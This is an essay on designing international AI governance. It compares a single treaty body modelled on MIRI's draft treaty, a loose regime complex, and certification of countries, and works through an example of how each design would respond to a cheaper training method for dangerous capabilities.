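AI falls between nuclear tests and biological weapons in how easily outsiders can detect it. A very large training run needs buildings and electricity that outsiders can find, much as they can detect a large explosion. A finished model's abilities are harder to judge, like the contents of a vaccine factory, because the same ability may serve a doctor or a terrorist. AI also changes faster than seismology did. The physics of an explosion was the same in 1996 as in 1976, so the Group of Scientific Experts could improve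 one basic design for twenty years. An AI group would have to keep changing what it was trying to detect.

Governments should therefore start work on detection before a panel agrees on the dangers of AI. They could now set up a separate technical group that includes American and Chinese scientists, with a long mandate and a duty to run trials. It might begin by having each country's experts check a declared training run at a neutral data centre, using a model that contains no secrets. The panel could review the results without running the trials itself.

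Governments should say before the trials begin how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. They might ask, for example, for a 90 percent chance of finding a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP within three months. If a trial fell short of that target, the scientists would know what they had to improve. Without a target, opponents could treat any missed run as proof that verification was impossible, and supporters would have no agreed standard for answering them.

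## Would one body, or a looser set of many, do better than two?

Keeping scientists and inspectors in separate organisations causes delay, because a finding has to pass from one to the other before anyone acts on it. A government worried about that delay might prefer one body that does everything, while a government that doubts it will ever see a treaty might prefer to let many smaller arrangements develop. Detailed proposals exist for both.

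### One body that tests, inspects and decides

The fullest plan for a single body is the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published in November 2025. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its limits would stay in place until researchers know how to build such a system safely, which could take decades.

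An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council would appoint for four years and could recall. The Technical Body's divisions would track chips, verify what the chips are doing, control research, collect information from member states and review new models. Two other divisions would handle law and administration.

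The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report its plans in advance, give the Technical Body supervised access to its code and data, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The run could use only methods on the Technical Body's whitelist. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored building.

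The same organisation would assess models and change these limits. The Technical Body would test models trained between the two thresholds and use the results to judge whether the thresholds were still low enough. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the thresholds, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. A new limit could follow a test result within a day because nobody would have to convene a panel or send a report to another organisation.

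That speed comes with a loss of independence, because the Technical Body would propose the rules, choose and run the tests, and judge whether its own limits had worked. It would give the United States and China everything it learned, but other members might get only a summary of test results. The Director-General could publish details if this seemed necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A scientist in Brazil would usually have no way to check why a limit had changed. A government that suspected the two powers of favouring their own companies would have no independent assessment to cite.

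The research controls create another difficulty. The treaty would ban some research into better training methods and require each member to punish people who did it anyway. Yet the Technical Body would also need those people to explain what new methods can do. Scher and colleagues would set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, but a researcher unsure whether a discovery counted as accidental might keep quiet.

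Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this treaty and sketch a path towards it that starts with joint declarations and secure channels between American and Chinese officials. The incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles one of those early steps, but it falls far short of letting Chinese inspectors approve American training runs.

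### Many bodies with no centre

The Carnegie Endowment takes the opposite view, that nobody will design the system as a whole. Its *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, with the work shared among the UN climate convention, the IPCC, the ozone treaty, development banks and networks of cities.

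The argument for a looser set of many bodies is that explaining the science, widening access to AI and restraining its military use require different skills, so it makes sense to give them to different institutions. Membership can also differ, so that every country might join a scientific body while a few capable states deal with a security problem. And governments can begin with non-binding declarations, which they can agree on much sooner than a treaty.

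The Carnegie Endowment also warns that, with nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate each other's work and leave gaps between them. A dissatisfied government can turn to another forum or found a rival one. To reduce these risks, it suggests agreeing on shared principles early and including rivals in some of the talks, as Britain did when it invited China to the Bletchley summit. Governments have tried both, with limited success, as the split at the Paris summit showed. The prediction has held up well. By 2026 there were two scientific reports, a network of safety institutes, and rival groups led by China and the United States.

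A panel and an agency could both belong to a regime complex. A paired design adds an obligation for one to respond to the other.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies. This looser system could still enforce rules. An International AI Organization would check whether a country had put minimum standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

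If these trade restrictions were a condition of certification, punishment would start by default and governments would have to organise to prevent it. This would reverse the usual problem with treaties, in which governments have to organise a punishment together and each hopes the others will bear the cost.

The proposal borrows heavily from aviation, where the UN's civil aviation body, ICAO, audits governments, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country falls short. An AI version would let developers show their secrets only to their own government. That matters because, as Trager and colleagues note, some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. A country without enough experts could ask the international AI organisation to monitor firms on its behalf.

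The scheme covers only civilian AI because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to be slow and do not want civilian rules to wait for it. As a result, a government could move a dangerous project into a military laboratory without losing its certificate.

Aviation also shows what happens when a trusted regulator makes a mistake. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on its judgment. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, in March 2019, and the FAA followed two days later. China did not need ICAO's permission, which is the best argument for a loose system. But it took a crash to show that the approval was wrong, and a wrongly approved AI model might do harm for months before anyone traced the harm to the model.

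### How centralised should AI governance be?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade and environmental agreements to compare one global body with many, and identified six considerations. They did not discuss a panel paired with an agency, so the last column of the table extends their reasoning to that case.

| Consideration | Example from history | Favours | Effect of pairing |
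|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with the WTO | One body | The agency has less authority if the panel disagrees with it |
| Efficiency and participation | Hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings and reports | One body | Two sets of meetings, which most countries could manage |
| Slowness and brittleness | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force | Many bodies | The panel can work while governments negotiate over the agency |
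| Breadth or depth | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join | Many bodies | The panel can be broad and the agency strict |
| Forum shopping | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another, then to the WTO | Either | A government can praise one body and ignore the other |
| Policy coordination | Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but only after decades | Either | Depends on whether the agency must respond to the panel |

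The strongest argument for a pair is that it can have both wide membership and strict rules, at least to some extent. Cihon and colleagues think a central body will probably have to choose between them, but with a pair, a country that would never admit inspectors may still send scientists to the panel. The number of members also affects speed. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 countries and took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. An agency with a few founding members could open years before a universal one.

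A pair also depends less on any one institution succeeding. If a single global body fails publicly, it may discredit later attempts, and if it survives without achieving much, it may block them. The UN panel can publish reports even if no one ever founds an agency.

No design is clearly better at resisting lobbying. A single body is cheaper for companies to lobby, but only the richest companies and governments can afford to send people to a dozen bodies. Governments have already tried more than one forum for an AI panel. Canada and France proposed one in 2018, the United States blocked it at the G7 the next year, and the negotiations moved to the OECD.

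Cihon and colleagues conclude that a good central body could be better than a scattered system, but that a badly designed one could be worse than none. They also warn that structure may be the wrong thing to fix, because reorganising the institutions will not change the leading powers' minds if they do not want limits.

### What pairing itself costs

The most obvious drawback of having two bodies is delay. The agency has to read the panel's finding, work out what it means for the rules and put a proposal to its board. Some mechanisms could shorten this delay. The ozone treaty's fixed review dates have worked for decades, and the European Union's reversed vote is already law, but the emergency power in MIRI's treaty is only a proposal.

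Each body can also blame the other. Suppose a model helps someone attack a hospital network. The panel could point to a warning on page 90 of its last report, and the agency could reply that the warning was too vague to enforce. Requiring the agency to respond to the panel's warnings would make it harder to shift blame. The United States has a similar requirement in transport, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the Board makes to the department, and give reasons for any refusal. The department still refuses some recommendations, but everyone can see that it did. None of the main proposals for an AI panel and agency includes such a duty.

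Two bodies may contradict each other. Cihon and colleagues give the example of hydrofluorocarbons, which the ozone treaty encouraged for almost thirty years although they warm the climate. The conflict arose because the ozone treaty and the climate agreements had different purposes, not because either side had its science wrong. Similarly, an AI panel worried about misuse might recommend that companies record more of what users do, while an agency worried about theft might tell them to store less.

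Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring for such conflicts by surveying officials and using software to compare the texts different bodies produce. Monitoring would find contradictions, but to settle them an AI agency would need a default source, like the one radiation agencies chose for radon. The agency could be free to depart from that source if it explained why.

Pressure on the scientists is harder to remedy because it grows with their influence. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing a limit, whatever its purpose. Others might work just as hard to keep the limit after it is no longer useful. Both groups would lobby a panel whose reports could lead to inspections of a data centre.

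The World Health Organization (WHO) faced this problem in 2009. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect once the WHO declared a flu pandemic. A committee of outside experts advised on the declaration, and the WHO kept their names secret to protect them from lobbying. The secrecy led critics to accuse it of hiding the experts' links to drug companies. Cihon and colleagues treat the episode as a case of undue corporate influence, although an independent review found no evidence of wrongdoing. The WHO now publishes the names of its emergency committee members. An AI panel should also name its experts, and its alerts should lead to a test of the model instead of a penalty. A false alarm would then delay a company by only a few weeks, which gives it less reason to attack the scientists.

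### One discovery under three designs

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, and a new method cuts that by a factor of 100, to 10²³. This is a severe test, because even the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 7, or two years of ordinary progress, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues.

A company with 1,000 H100 chips uses the method to train a model for about three days, without knowing what the model will be able to do. In the paired design and the looser system, developers must notify someone only if they plan to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The paired design also has an emergency power like the one in MIRI's treaty, but its agency waits for the panel before using it. The times in the table start from the day training begins, except those for the single body, which start from the day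 the company reports its plan. All the times are assumptions except the three days of training and the thirty-day limit.

| | Single body | Panel and agency | National regulators with certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Inspectors reading the code, on day 7 | A safety institute that hears about the model, on day 33 | The same institute, on day 33 |
| Who judges the danger | The Technical Body | The institute by day 47, then the panel by day 68 | The institute, by day 47 |
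| Who acts | Inspectors refuse the run on day 7, and the Director-General can lower the threshold | The head of the agency, on day 69 | The company's own regulator, on day 50 |
| When the limit covers other countries | Same day, for thirty days unless the Council approves it | Same day, for thirty days unless the board confirms it | After about two years, once a new standard has passed and auditors have checked it |

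The single body is by far the fastest, and the model is never built. The inspectors would refuse any method missing from the whitelist, so they would not need to know that this one was dangerous. For the same reason, they would refuse a harmless method that could make medical AI cheaper.

The single body acts sooner mostly because of its rules. It notices early because developers must report runs above 10²² FLOP, and a pair could adopt that rule too. Merging the two bodies saves only the 21 days in which the panel reviews the institute's result. The pair could also save those days if the institute sent its result directly to the agency and the panel reviewed it during the thirty-day emergency limit. The agency would then act on day 48. If developers also had to give notice of any run above 10²² FLOP that used an unfamiliar method, the institute could test the model as soon as training ended,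 and the agency could act on about day 18. Many small laboratories would have to file notices, but this is much less of a burden than receiving inspectors.

Under a system of national regulators, the company's own regulator would act sooner than the original pair, because it doesn't have to wait for a panel or a board. But a training method can spread to other countries through a single published paper. Regulators there could copy the first decision quickly, as they did with the 737 MAX, but one that doubted the danger or wanted the business could delay acting until the auditors arrived.

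None of the three would reliably catch someone who used the method in secret. MIRI's treaty allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues chose that limit partly because 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but they could reach 10²³ in about ten weeks. To make 10²³ take two years, the Director-General would have to lower the limit to fewer than two chips, which would affect many small businesses and university departments.

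If a member suspected a secret training run, the treaty would give the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Once the Council had called for an inspection, the government would have 24 hours to open the site. But the Council can call for an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. An agency whose board decided by majority could order an inspection over the accused country's objection, though it would still need that country to let the inspectors in.
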